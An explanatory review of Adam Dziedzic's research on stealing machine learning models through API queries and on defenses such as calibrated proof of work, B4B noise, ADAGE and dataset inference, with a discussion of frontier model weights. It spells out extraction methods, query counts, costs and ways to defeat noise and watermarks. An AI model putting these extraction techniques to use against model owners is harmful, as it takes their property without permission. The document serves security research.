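# Adam Dziedzic's model stealing research and the protection of frontier model weights

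## How few queries it takes to copy a model behind an API

Adam Dziedzic is a machine learning security researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. He and his co-authors have measured how few queries an outsider needs to copy a model, and have built and tested defenses. According to CISPA, he earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago, worked with Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute until 2023, and now co-leads the SprintML group at CISPA. The European Research Council has awarded a Starting Grant to his project DataProvenance4GenAI (idw, *ERC Starting Grant for Adam Dziedzic*, 2026).

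Companies often keep their models on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send inputs, called queries, and receive the model's outputs. Model stealing, or model extraction, means training a copy on those outputs without seeing the victim model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The copy behaves like the victim but has different weights. In weight theft, someone takes the file of weights from the owner's systems and can then run the model itself. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it without permission is a form of model stealing, as in the campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026. Dziedzic's papers study copies of the behavior of small models, so anything they imply about the weights of frontier models, the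 most capable systems of the leading companies, is an inference.

Many of the models attacked in these papers are encoders, which turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation or embedding. Other programs then use this list for searching or sorting.

The papers divide defenses into four classes. Proactive defenses act before a copy is made, by increasing the effort copying takes. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) requires users to solve a computing puzzle before they can read an answer. Active defenses degrade the model's answers. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023), for example, adds noise to the answers suspicious users receive. Passive defenses monitor incoming queries for signs of an attack. Reactive defenses come after the copying,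 when the owner checks a suspect model for a watermark or for statistical traces of the original training data.

### Training a copy on representations

In 2022, encoders were a new kind of product, and most research on model stealing still focused on classifiers, which return a label such as "truck". In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) asked whether encoders were easier to steal than classifiers. The encoders they attacked had been trained on unlabeled images, using a method that gives two altered versions of the same picture similar representations.

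The attack is simple. The attacker sends an image to the API and stores the representation that comes back, then runs the same image through an encoder of its own, which at the start returns unrelated numbers. A loss function measures how far apart the two lists lie. The attacker adjusts the weights of its own encoder to shrink that distance, and repeats the procedure over all the images it has queried. In the plainest version it minimizes the mean squared error

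(1/N) Σᵢ ‖f_copy(xᵢ) − f_victim(xᵢ)‖²

where x₁ to x_N are the query images and f(x) is the representation of x. A loss called InfoNCE adds a second demand: the copy's representation of an image must lie close to the victim's representation of that image and far from those of other images. The choice can matter a great deal. In one pair of runs with 200,000 queries each, the copy trained on squared error scored 22.6% on a hard image task and the copy trained with InfoNCE scored 53.4%.

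More elaborate attacks worked less well than directly imitating the encoder's representations. Owners train encoders of this type together with a small extra network, the projection head, which they usually discard afterwards. Dziedzic and colleagues tried to rebuild that head and then copy the encoder through it. With 9,000 queries against a victim that scored 79.0%, this method produced a copy that scored 59.9%, while direct imitation produced one that scored 76.9%. The attacker therefore has little need to know how the owner trained the model.

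A representation reveals more about the victim model than a label does. A label for one of ten classes carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, while the ImageNet encoder in these experiments returned 2,048 numbers per image, or about 65,000 bits at 32-bit precision. Most of those bits are redundant because the numbers depend on one another, but the representation still carries far more information than the label. Two photographs of different trucks get the same label but different representations, which show how close the victim model places them to each other, to buses and to everything else the attacker has asked about. Each representation also gives the copy many training targets at once. The smaller victim encoders returned 512 numbers per image, so 9,000 queries would give an attacker 4.6 million target values, compared with 9,000 labels from a classifier.

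Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on a victim encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They copied the encoder once from its representations and once from the labels it produced after they added a final layer to make it a classifier. The copy made from representations reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, and the copy made from labels reached 66.9%.

The gap widened on tasks whose classes were not among the victim's labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the copy made from representations scored 69.6% and the copy made from labels scored 38.1%. This would be expected if labels omit information the classifier does not need for its own ten classes. The victim scored 65.1% on SVHN, less than the copy made from representations, so these accuracies measure how useful a copy is and only loosely how closely it matches the victim.

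### What 250,000 queries bought

The larger experiment used a public encoder trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, without using the labels. Dziedzic and colleagues scored each copy by freezing it, adding a single linear layer on top, and training that layer on the full labeled training set of another task. The table shows the percentage accuracy of copies trained with InfoNCE on ImageNet pictures.

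| Model | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | STL10 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.9 | 79.4 | 94.9 | 90.3 | 71.5 |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 90.2 | 71.5 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Copy, 200,000 queries | 90.5 | 48.3 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 53.4 |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 89.0 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 38.9 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 88.5 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 35.1 |

In their introduction, Dziedzic and colleagues highlighted their result on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their copy scored 90.5% after 200,000 queries, one sixth of the number of images used to train the victim. A copy made with only 50,000 queries already scored 88.5%, and five times as many queries added less than two points. Small pictures of clothes are easy to sort even with a weak encoder, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that the attacker has copied much of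 the victim's ability.

Matching the victim on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, takes more queries. The copy made with 50,000 queries scored 35.1%, about half the victim's accuracy, and the copy made with 250,000 was still 14.5 points short. An attacker who wanted only a clothing classifier could have stopped after queries equal to 4% of the number of examples the victim was trained on, but about a fifth of that number was not enough to copy the encoder's general ability. The experiment stopped at 250,000 queries, so it is unknown how many more would have closed the gap. The house-number scores fall and then rise as queries increase, which suggests that any single figure is quite noisy.

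An attacker interested in one task could choose queries that resemble its data. A copy of the same ImageNet victim, trained with 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures as queries and the squared-error loss, reached 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR100, whose pictures look much like those of CIFAR10. It reached only 27.3% on STL10, where the victim scored 94.9%.

How closely the attacker's data resembles the victim's training data matters as much as the number of queries. When Dziedzic and colleagues attacked the CIFAR10 victim with 50,000 queries of house-number pictures, the copy scored 71.8% on CIFAR10. With 9,000 unused CIFAR10 pictures and the same loss function, the copy scored 75.5%. Having the exact training images gave no clear advantage. For the ImageNet victim, 50,000 pictures from the training set and 50,000 from the test set gave nearly equal results on CIFAR100.

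The query counts in the proof-of-work paper show the same pattern for older attacks on classifiers. The MixMatch attack, which uses unlabeled images from the right domain, needed fewer than 10,000 labels to copy a CIFAR10 classifier. An attack that used only synthetic images needed the victim's raw scores and 20 million queries, 400 times the number of images in the CIFAR10 training set (50,000).

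### Sentences and graphs

A year later the group turned to text. *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023) reported copying sentence encoders with as few as one query for every 40 of the victim's training examples, compared with about one for every five in the image experiments. That figure is the best case, and the conditions favored the attacker. The victims started from TinyBERT, BERT base or RoBERTa large, all public language models, and were further trained on pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, objected that the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data and could choose similar ones for the copy. They also considered the benchmark, SentEval, too simple to show what a modern encoder can do. Both objections seem right,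 and the second is similar to the earlier point about Fashion-MNIST.

The newest attack targets graph neural networks, which are models for data made up of items and the links between them, such as a social network. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), an AAAI 2026 paper that Dziedzic co-authored, limits the attacker to 100 queries, each returning only a class label. The group's previous attack, in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024), relied on the victim model's representations.

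The new method uses no queries on the encoder. When a graph model has to handle items it has never seen, an encoder with random, untrained weights works nearly as well as a trained one. In earlier research on a Reddit benchmark, a classifier scored 93.3% with a random encoder and 94.0% with a trained one. So the attacker runs its own unlabeled items through a random encoder, groups the results into 100 clusters, and queries the victim model for the label of the item nearest the center of each cluster. The attacker then trains a small classifier on those 100 labels to complete the copy. On the Physics benchmark, the whole procedure took about six seconds on a single processor.

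The copy scored 91.2% on Physics, where the victim scored 96.0%. Podhajski and colleagues say the previous best method needed about 5,000 queries and about fifteen times the computation for a similar score. The copy did worse on other datasets, scoring 82.5% against the victim's 94.8% on Reddit and 78.4% against 93.9% on a computer science dataset. In tests on small citation networks, the attacker first trained an encoder on its own unlabeled data. With only ten queries, one version of the copy then reached 57.7% against the victim's 83.3% on Cora and 69.9% against 80.0% on Pubmed. When the victim returned random wrong labels 10% of the time as a simple defense, the copy's Physics score fell only to 90.0%.

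The drop from 5,000 queries to 100 overstates the advance, because Physics is an easy dataset. In the same paper, a model trained from scratch on 100 randomly chosen labels scored 89.9% on Physics, and an older attack limited to 100 queries but given access to representations scored 90.6%. Reddit is better evidence for the method, because the model trained from scratch reached only 47.0% on it.

The attacker takes only 100 labels from the victim, which on some tasks a person could write by hand in an afternoon. No part of the copy's encoder comes from the victim. The attacker must also already have plenty of in-distribution data, which in the experiments came from the same dataset as the victim's. Such an attack would therefore do real harm to an owner whose advantage is scarce expert labels, but much less to one whose advantage is its data or an expensive encoder.

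### Size, architecture and money

The victim models in these experiments are all small. The ImageNet encoder is a ResNet-50, with roughly 25 million weights, and BERT base has 110 million. Frontier language models are several orders of magnitude larger, and none of the experiments shows how the number of queries grows with the victim's size. Chatbots also return text rather than bare labels or representations, so the encoder figures do not directly apply to them.

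Attackers in these papers often built the copy on an architecture similar to the victim's. In the proof-of-work paper, this choice was deliberate, because earlier studies had found that shallower copies could perform worse. A similar architecture helps the attacker, but other groups have copied models without one. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied encoders from Google and OpenAI and a paid one from Clarifai. They reported that the copies had similar functionality even when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the distribution of the training data.

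A good guess at the architecture still saves queries. Tamber and colleagues used BERT as the starting point for copies of two commercial text encoders, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere. They suspected from public clues that Cohere's model was also built from BERT. On searches similar to the training material, a Cohere copy trained on 100,000 examples scored 67.5 on a standard measure of search quality, while an OpenAI copy trained on 400,000 scored 64.9. The two original models scored almost the same.

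Dziedzic's papers mostly measure an attack by the number of queries it makes per example in the victim model's training set. This ratio leaves out the price of a query. It also leaves out computation, because the owner may train on each image hundreds of times and the attacker must train a model too. *On stealing and defending self-supervised models*, a blog post by Dziedzic and Papernot, does quote other researchers' figures of about $5,714 to train a ResNet-50 encoder and about $72 to steal one.

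The best figures for commercial models come from Tamber and colleagues, who spent under $300 per copy. Their largest copy of OpenAI's encoder took a large number of queries (8.7 million texts) but cost only about $88 in API fees and $198 in rented computing. The copy was imperfect, averaging 46.7 across a broad set of unfamiliar search tasks, compared with 52.5 for the original.

None of these copies contains the victim's weights, but in at least one case queries have recovered a small part of a model's weights. Tamber and colleagues describe a 2024 attack in which Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used targeted queries to extract a language model's projection layer and to work out the undisclosed internal width of OpenAI models. Carlini's group saw no immediate practical use for the attack.

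## Experiments on defenses that slow or spoil copying

An owner who sells access to a model has to answer queries, so a defense that works during an attack can only make the answers take more effort to get or make them less useful for training a copy. Either kind of defense should spare paying customers, so it has to tell them apart from attackers. Dziedzic's group tried requiring more effort in 2022, with calibrated proof of work, and adding noise to the answers in 2023, with B4B.

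### Puzzles that get harder as a user learns more

Calibrated proof of work protects classifiers by making users solve a puzzle before they see each answer. The server estimates how much each query reveals and adds this to the user's running total. The puzzle gets harder the more that total exceeds what a normal user would have reached after the same number of queries.

Dziedzic and colleagues took the estimate from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much an output discloses about the data behind it. The owner trains many extra models, called teachers, on its own training data and lets each one vote on the label of the incoming image. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any particular training example. If they split, the answer depends on details of the data, and the query counts as more costly. The calculation adds random noise to the vote counts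 and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. That probability is at most

½ Σᵢ erfc((n_win − nᵢ) / 2σ)

where n_win is the winner's vote count, the sum runs over the losing classes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and erfc is a function that drops quickly from 1 towards 0 as its input grows. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the experiments used 250 teachers and σ = 10. A vote of 240 to 10 then gives a probability of practically zero, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%.

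The server uses records of legitimate use to predict the total information a normal user's queries would reveal. Puzzle time grows exponentially with the gap x between the predicted and actual totals (the experiments used 1.0075ˣ). A gap in either direction makes the puzzles harder, so a user whose queries reveal unusually little is also slowed. One MNIST attacker had a lower total than the normal user but waited slightly longer, 91.1 seconds against 83.9.

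The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which Bitcoin mining also uses. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending that makes the whole string's hash, a scrambled number of fixed length, begin with k zero bits. Guessing is the only practical method. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so finding a solution takes 2ᵏ hashes on average, while the server needs one hash to check it. Twenty zero bits take about a million guesses, and each further bit doubles the work. At 30 bits, the group's program took about 47 minutes.

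Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty so that a normal user's time would at most double. The table shows how long it took to collect all the answers and how accurate a copy trained on them was.

| Victim | Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unseen digits, normal user | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 83.9 s | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Unseen digits, MixMatch attack | 8,000 | 58.9 s | 67.1 s | 99.5% |
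| MNIST | Unrelated ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 21,283 s (5.9 hours) | 98.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Unseen CIFAR10 pictures, MixMatch attack | 8,000 | 131.8 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 pictures | 30,000 | 494.4 s | 86,185 s (23.9 hours) | 87.8% |
| CIFAR10 | Synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

An attacker who sent unrelated photographs to the MNIST classifier waited 289 times as long as without the defense. But the wait was still short for someone copying a valuable model. Even copying the CIFAR10 classifier took only 86,185 seconds, or about a day of computing. The 34-day attack was already slow, and the puzzles made it about nine times slower.

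These times also depend on hardware. The group ran its puzzles in Python and acknowledged that users with faster chips would solve them sooner. A graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes per second, so it could solve the 47-minute puzzle in about a second. The owner could set harder puzzles, but these would shut out customers with ordinary computers. In a blog post about the method, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot mention charging more money for revealing queries as an alternative. That would avoid the problem because the charge would not depend on the user's hardware.

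The defense also requires more computation from the model's owner. The CIFAR10 experiments needed 50 teachers, and those on MNIST and SVHN needed 250. Estimating the leakage raised the time to label 64 SVHN images from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. A variant that takes less computation needs only one model, because it replaces the teachers' votes with the true labels of the training examples most similar to the query.

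### Attackers who look like customers

Calibrated proof of work makes users do more computation when their queries look unusual, but the most successful attack in the tests, MixMatch, used ordinary queries. On MNIST, the defense added eight seconds to the attack, and the copy was 99.5% accurate, slightly above the victim's 99.4%. On SVHN, the defense lengthened the attack from 277.8 to 286.3 seconds, and the copy again scored higher than the victim.

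Even the answers given to a normal user were enough to train a 98.4% accurate copy of the MNIST classifier. A better estimate of leakage would not help here, because normal users and attackers send the server the same kind of images and differ only in what they do with the answers.

Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to collect in-distribution data. Attackers who use MixMatch need twice as many images as they send to the model, because MixMatch also trains on unlabeled ones. This argument is strong for hospital scans but weak for digits or everyday photographs. The defense therefore works best where data are scarce, which already makes copying harder.

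The defense holds up fairly well against attackers who lack such data. The group tested an attacker who knew exactly how much delay each ImageNet photograph would add and sent only those that added the least. With the one-model version of the estimate, this attacker still needed 24,474 seconds to copy the MNIST classifier, compared with 42,513 for one who chose photographs at random.

Sybil accounts, which are several accounts run by one party, are a more serious problem. Puzzle difficulty grows exponentially with the gap on a single account, so spreading queries over many accounts should keep each gap small and cut the total work. Dziedzic and colleagues argued that every account must still solve its own puzzles. They also proposed setting the difficulty of each query's puzzle separately, regardless of who sends it, but left building and testing this to future work.

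### Why odd queries are hard to spot for encoders

Query detection, which looks for signs of an attack without changing the answers, also depends on attackers behaving unusually. PRADA, a detector from 2019, assumes that normal queries follow a bell-curve pattern and that attackers mix natural images with artificial ones. It does not generalize to attackers who send only natural images.

The difficulty is worse for encoders. Photographs of dogs stand out when someone sends them to a digit classifier, but customers choose what to use an encoder for, so almost any natural picture or sentence is a legitimate query. In their paper on stealing encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues judged existing forms of detection and proof of work inadequate. An encoder has no labels for teachers to vote on, and each answer reveals more than a classifier's. An attacker who imitates the representations directly also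 doesn't need to send several altered versions of one picture, a pattern that might have revealed the attack.

### B4B: noise that grows with coverage

Dubiński and colleagues measured how much of the encoder's representation space a user has explored, instead of checking whether any single query looks odd. They assume that a customer has one narrow task, such as sorting pictures of clothes, and that the representations for this task lie close together. An attacker who wants to copy the whole encoder needs representations from across the space.

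To measure coverage, B4B sorts representations into 4,096 buckets with a hash function that tends to put similar ones in the same bucket. The function works like twelve random cuts through the space of representations. Each representation falls on one side of each cut, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The number of buckets affects how much of the total a set of queries fills. With 256 buckets, about 50,000 ImageNet queries filled them all, and with 16,384, ImageNet queries never filled more than 40%. With 4,096, queries from customers' tasks such as CIFAR10 and SVHN filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries, while about 100,000 ImageNet queries filled 80%.

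The server then adds random noise to every number in the representation. Its standard deviation is

σ = λ · (e^(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1)

where c is the fraction of buckets the user has filled, α is the noise the owner wants a user to get at coverage β, and λ keeps the curve flat at the start. The main experiments used α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 10⁻⁶, which simplifies the formula to

σ = 10⁻⁶ · (10^(7.5c) − 1)

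At 30% coverage, 10^(7.5 × 0.3) is about 178, so the noise is about 0.0002. The noise doubles with every four percentage points of coverage, reaching 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. In the group's tests, noise of about 0.5, which a user reaches at 76% coverage, reduced classifiers built on the representations to guessing.

An attacker could open several accounts and explore a different region with each, so B4B also transforms the representations differently for every account, for instance by shuffling the numbers or applying a random affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). This barely affects a customer who trains a classifier on the transformed numbers. But an attacker who wants to combine answers from two accounts must first send some of the same queries from both and learn to translate between the two sets of representations.

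The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10, for a customer using the encoder and for copies made by attackers.

| User | Queries | No defense | B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whole CIFAR10 task | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, ImageNet pictures | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker, ImageNet pictures | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, pictures from the web | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Attacker with two accounts | 50,000 each | not tested | 39.6% |
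| Attacker with six accounts | 16,700 each | not tested | 26.6% |

These results are much better than those from uniform noise. When Dubiński and colleagues added the same heavy noise (σ = 10) to every user's outputs, the copy made with 50,000 queries scored 36.3%, about the same as under B4B, but the customer's accuracy fell to 65.1%.

Under B4B, the attacker with 100,000 queries did barely better than random guessing among ten classes, and worse than the attacker with 50,000. An attacker who noticed this would stop early, or discard the later answers and keep the nearly clean early ones. The paper reports single-account attacks only at 50,000 and 100,000 queries, so it doesn't show how good a copy such an attacker could make.

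Using extra accounts did not make the attack succeed, partly because the two-account attacker used 10,000 queries per account to learn how to translate between the accounts' representations. With ten accounts, no usable data remained after translation. The affine transformations look like the weaker part of the protection, though. If the mapping is reversible and the answers contain no noise, 2,049 suitable matching pairs are in principle enough to work out the translation for representations of 2,048 numbers. Turning representations into strings of zeros and ones resisted translation best, but it lowered a customer's accuracy on SVHN from 75.5% to 68.4%.

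The owner must also tune B4B for each encoder. The group had to raise α from 1 to 1,000 for DINO, whose representations are about a thousand times larger. Setting β to 30% made the defense stricter and lowered the customer's CIFAR10 score by more than two points, although lowering α as well recovered most of that loss.

### Removing the noise

An attacker can also try to remove a defense's changes from the answers before training on them. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, did this by training models to recognize which defense an owner uses and to estimate the original representation. The largest gain they report is 24.63 percentage points on MNIST, where a copy's accuracy rose from 71.24% to 95.87% against a combination of rounding and noise. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the same attack against the same defense gained only five points, from 55.20% to 60.23%.

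Ren and colleagues tested their attack against rounding, fixed Gaussian noise, keeping only the largest numbers in a representation, and mixtures of these, but not against B4B. They describe B4B as a detection method and concede that such methods may affect their attack, depending on how the attacker chooses queries. They also say that many detection systems return distorted answers, which their method could still clean. This is plausible for B4B's noise at moderate coverage. But B4B also scrambles each account's representations differently, and a cleaning model trained on ordinary representations might not work on the scrambled ones.

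The result weakens the case for simple noise, including the uniform noise that B4B outperformed. It also illustrates a complaint in *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical paper on model stealing, that the field often lacks standard ways to evaluate attacks and defenses, since B4B's good scores come from attacks its designers chose.

### The same idea for graphs

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) extends the coverage idea to graph neural networks. Graphs tend to contain communities, which are groups of items with many links to one another, such as people who attended the same school. The server assigns each query to the nearest community in the training graph and tracks τ, the fraction of communities that the user's queries have reached. If the model returns representations, ADAGE adds noise according to B4B's formula.

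Noise works poorly on class probabilities, because the top label often survives it and a label alone is enough for copying. ADAGE therefore swaps the top class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − 2τ)))

A user who has touched 10% of communities gets a swap about once in 3,000 answers. The rate rises to about 2% at 30% coverage, one half at 50%, and 98% at 70%.

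On ACM, a network of 3,025 research papers in three classes, the defense cut one copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 36.9%, close to guessing. Users who stayed within one community got between 87.3% and 88.7% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the unprotected model on the whole test set. Attackers who adapted to the defense did better. One who knew the communities and mostly stayed inside one used the model's representations to make a copy that scored 55.2%, compared with 87.3% without the defense. Another repeated every query and averaged the answers to reduce the noise. This helped little up to 200 repetitions, and at 2,000 the copy was still about 14 points worse than one made without the defense. Xu and colleagues note that always adding the same noise to the same query would block this attack.

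ADAGE could also help against the 100-query attack on graph models, which spreads its queries in the way that ADAGE penalizes. This is a guess, however, because the main tests used three older attacks.

### Chatbot users range widely too

Neither Dziedzic's group nor Ren's tested these defenses on a general chatbot, so any conclusion about one is an inference. The assumption least likely to hold for a chatbot is that each customer asks about a narrow range of topics. One person may ask about a tax form, a rash and a broken Python script in the same afternoon, and a company that builds a product on the API may send thousands of people's questions through one account. Xu and colleagues admit that normal users with highly diverse queries may face stronger penalties. They consider such users rare for graph models, but they are common among chatbot customers. The assumption that attackers ask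 about a wide range of topics is also weak, since someone who wants to copy only a chatbot's programming skill can ask only about programming and look like a software company.

In-distribution data for a chatbot would be easy to get, since it consists of the sort of questions people ask it, which anyone can write or collect. The realistic attacker on a chatbot is therefore probably the one who had to do almost no extra work in the proof-of-work experiments.

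The penalties do not carry over easily to generated text either. A classifier can tolerate a little noise in a list of 2,048 numbers, but a wrong dosage or line of code can harm the customer who relies on it. Nor can a provider shuffle each account's output, because people have to read it. Xu and colleagues similarly offer no per-account transformation for labels, and suggest measuring the leakage of each query instead, as in proof of work. A chatbot would need a new way to estimate that leakage, because its answers are not votes among a fixed set of classes and training 50 extra frontier models to act as teachers is impractical.

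Raising the attacker's costs carries over best to models that output text, because a company can charge for text as easily as for labels and can limit what each account buys, provided that it can tell which accounts belong together. Xu and colleagues write that "defenses cannot guarantee absolute prevention of model stealing" and aim to make copying more expensive than training a similar model from scratch. That target is demanding, because even if copying cost a hundred times more, the copies Tamber and colleagues made of commercial text encoders would cost only about $30,000 each, which many companies could afford.

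## Statistical tests that a suspect model was copied

Proof of work and B4B no longer help once a copy exists. The owner can then only examine the suspect model for signs of where it came from. Such signs may show that the suspect learned from the owner's data or from the outputs of the owner's model, and neither implies the other. Two companies that download the same web pages share data even if neither has copied the other's model. An attacker who sends its own pictures to an API can copy a model without seeing the owner's training data.

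Dataset inference looks for traces of a particular training set in a suspect model. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced it for classifiers in *Dataset Inference*, arguing that every copy must contain some information from the victim model's training data. Classifiers tend to place their training examples slightly further from the boundaries between classes than other examples. This difference is too small to mean much for one image, but it can be detected across many. For example, a method that guesses correctly 53% of the time whether an image was in the training set would get about 5,300 of 10,000 images right, while coin flips would nearly always get between 4,900 and 5,100.

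Maini and colleagues reported more than 99% confidence after revealing only 50 training examples. They counted detecting either stolen data or a stolen model as a success, so a positive result does not show which was stolen.

### Testing an encoder

Encoders have no class boundaries, and they overfit less than classifiers. When Dziedzic and colleagues simply compared an encoder's loss on training images and unseen images, the signal was much weaker than for classifiers. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, compared the distributions of the representations instead:

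1. An arbitrator, such as a law enforcement agency, splits the owner's private training images into two parts. For the ImageNet victim, each part had 100,000 images.
2. The arbitrator runs the first part through the suspect encoder and fits a Gaussian mixture model to the representations. This model describes them as overlapping bell-shaped clouds (50 for ImageNet) and assigns a higher likelihood to points where the clouds are dense.
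3. The arbitrator runs the other part, and a set of unseen images from the same distribution, through the same encoder and calculates the average log-likelihood of each set.
4. A t-test checks whether the average for the private images exceeds the average for the unseen images by more than chance would explain.

The split matters because the mixture model would fit the images it was trained on too well, whatever the encoder had learned from. If the encoder learned from the private images, directly or through the victim, the held-back part should resemble the first part more closely than the unseen images do.

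The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the encoder treated both sets alike. Dziedzic and colleagues judge an encoder stolen when p is below 0.05. That threshold would flag about one innocent encoder in twenty even if every assumption of the test held. The probability that a suspect is innocent also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test, so the p-value should not be read as that probability.

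The table shows the p-values for copies of the ImageNet encoder.

| Queries | ImageNet pictures | House-number pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.079 |
| 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.065 |
| 30,000 | 0.11 | 0.090 |
| 40,000 | 0.0036 | 0.045 |
| 50,000 | 0.0004 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0021 |
| 250,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

Every model in the table is a real copy, and the test missed all those made with 30,000 queries or fewer. A high p-value therefore does not show that a suspect model is independent, and Dziedzic and colleagues call such a result inconclusive. Most of the copies the test missed were poor, but some were good enough for an easy task. A copy made with 10,000 house-number queries scored 87.5% on Fashion-MNIST, about four points below the victim model.

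The p-values are also erratic. With CIFAR10 images as queries, p was about 10⁻²⁰ at 10,000 queries but 0.09 at 30,000, so a single tiny p-value deserves some suspicion.

For comparison, Dziedzic and colleagues tested two independent encoders, which had no contact with the ImageNet victim or its data. The one trained on SVHN had a p-value of 0.54, and the one trained on CIFAR100 had a p-value of 0.075, lower than those of several real copies. The paper reports six such comparisons across three victims, with no false alarms. Six is very few, since even a test that wrongly flagged 39% of independent encoders would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

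The test requires the arbitrator to have access to the private data and the encoders, and the unseen images must come from the same distribution as the training images. To guarantee this, the group's protocol pools all the data and splits it at random before training. For SVHN, whose standard training and test sets differ slightly, the group merged the two and trained a victim model on a random 80%. An owner who has already trained on all their data has no such held-out set.

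An attacker gains little by disguising the copy's outputs. After the group shuffled the numbers in each representation of an ImageNet copy, the test still gave p = 0.0007, because the arbitrator fits the mixture model to whatever outputs the suspect model returns.

### Marks that only a copy would carry

Dziedzic and colleagues also measured how closely a suspect's representations match the victim's, which is more direct evidence of copying. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 for the copy made with 250,000 ImageNet queries and about 0.002 for both independent encoders. An encoder trained from scratch on the same images would probably also score low, because separate training runs arrange the numbers in their representations differently, but they did not test one.

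Unlike dataset inference, this measure is easy to defeat. Shuffling the numbers cut one copy's score from 0.39 to 0.005. A second measure, based on mutual information, survived shuffling but did not separate the models well. The copies scored 0.86 to 0.96, and the independent encoders scored 0.75 and 0.81.

An owner can also plant a signal in advance. In their paper on stealing encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues rotated each training image by two random angles, one below 180° and one above. They trained both the encoder and a small extra network so that the network could tell from a representation which range the angle came from. A copy that imitates the encoder's representations picks up this signal too. On an unrelated encoder, the small network is right about half the time.

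The test detected this watermark even in copies made with few queries, giving p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for copies of a CIFAR10 encoder made with 10,000. A model trained from scratch on the same images should not carry the watermark, since the owner adds it to the model without changing the data.

The watermark depends on two assumptions, which the paper calls heavy. One is that honestly trained encoders do not contain this exact information. This is doubtful for rotation, because predicting how far an image has been turned is a known way of training encoders. The owner's small network depends on how the numbers in the victim's outputs are arranged, which should prevent some false alarms. But an attacker could therefore probably hide the watermark by shuffling the numbers in the copy's outputs, which the paper did not test.

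The other assumption is that the attacker cannot guess the watermark task and remove the signal without essentially training from scratch. An owner must also retrain an existing encoder to add the watermark, which is expensive for a large model.

Older watermarks for classifiers, which teach the model to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern appears in the image, often disappear when the model is copied. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MOVE*, found that one such pattern worked on the original model every time but on a copy only 3.84% of the time. Image generators have a similar problem. According to *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025), a method called ZoDiac can mark one model's pictures, but the mark does not transfer to a second model trained on them.

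### Innocent models that look stolen

The most serious objection to dataset inference is that it can flag an honest developer's model as stolen. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, split the CIFAR10 training images at random into two halves and trained a victim model on one and an independent model on the other. Although the independent model was trained on none of the victim's images, the classifier version of the test flagged it as stolen, with p around 10⁻⁸. The same experiment on CIFAR100 gave p around 0.01. Revealing more of the private images strengthened the false positive.

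Szyller and colleagues also explain why the original experiments did not reveal this. The independent model in those experiments had trained on the same public images that the owner used to tune the test, which probably made the test look better than it was.

Li and colleagues got the same result with two different architectures, trained on separate halves of CIFAR10. The test judged each model stolen from the other, with p between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. In a later comparison, an independent CIFAR10 model got p = 10⁻³¹, which is stronger evidence of theft than the 10⁻³ for real copies made through queries. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which repaints a tenth of the training images in the style of an oil painting and looks for the effect in the suspect model, but Szyller and colleagues found the same flaw and had no competing method to promote.

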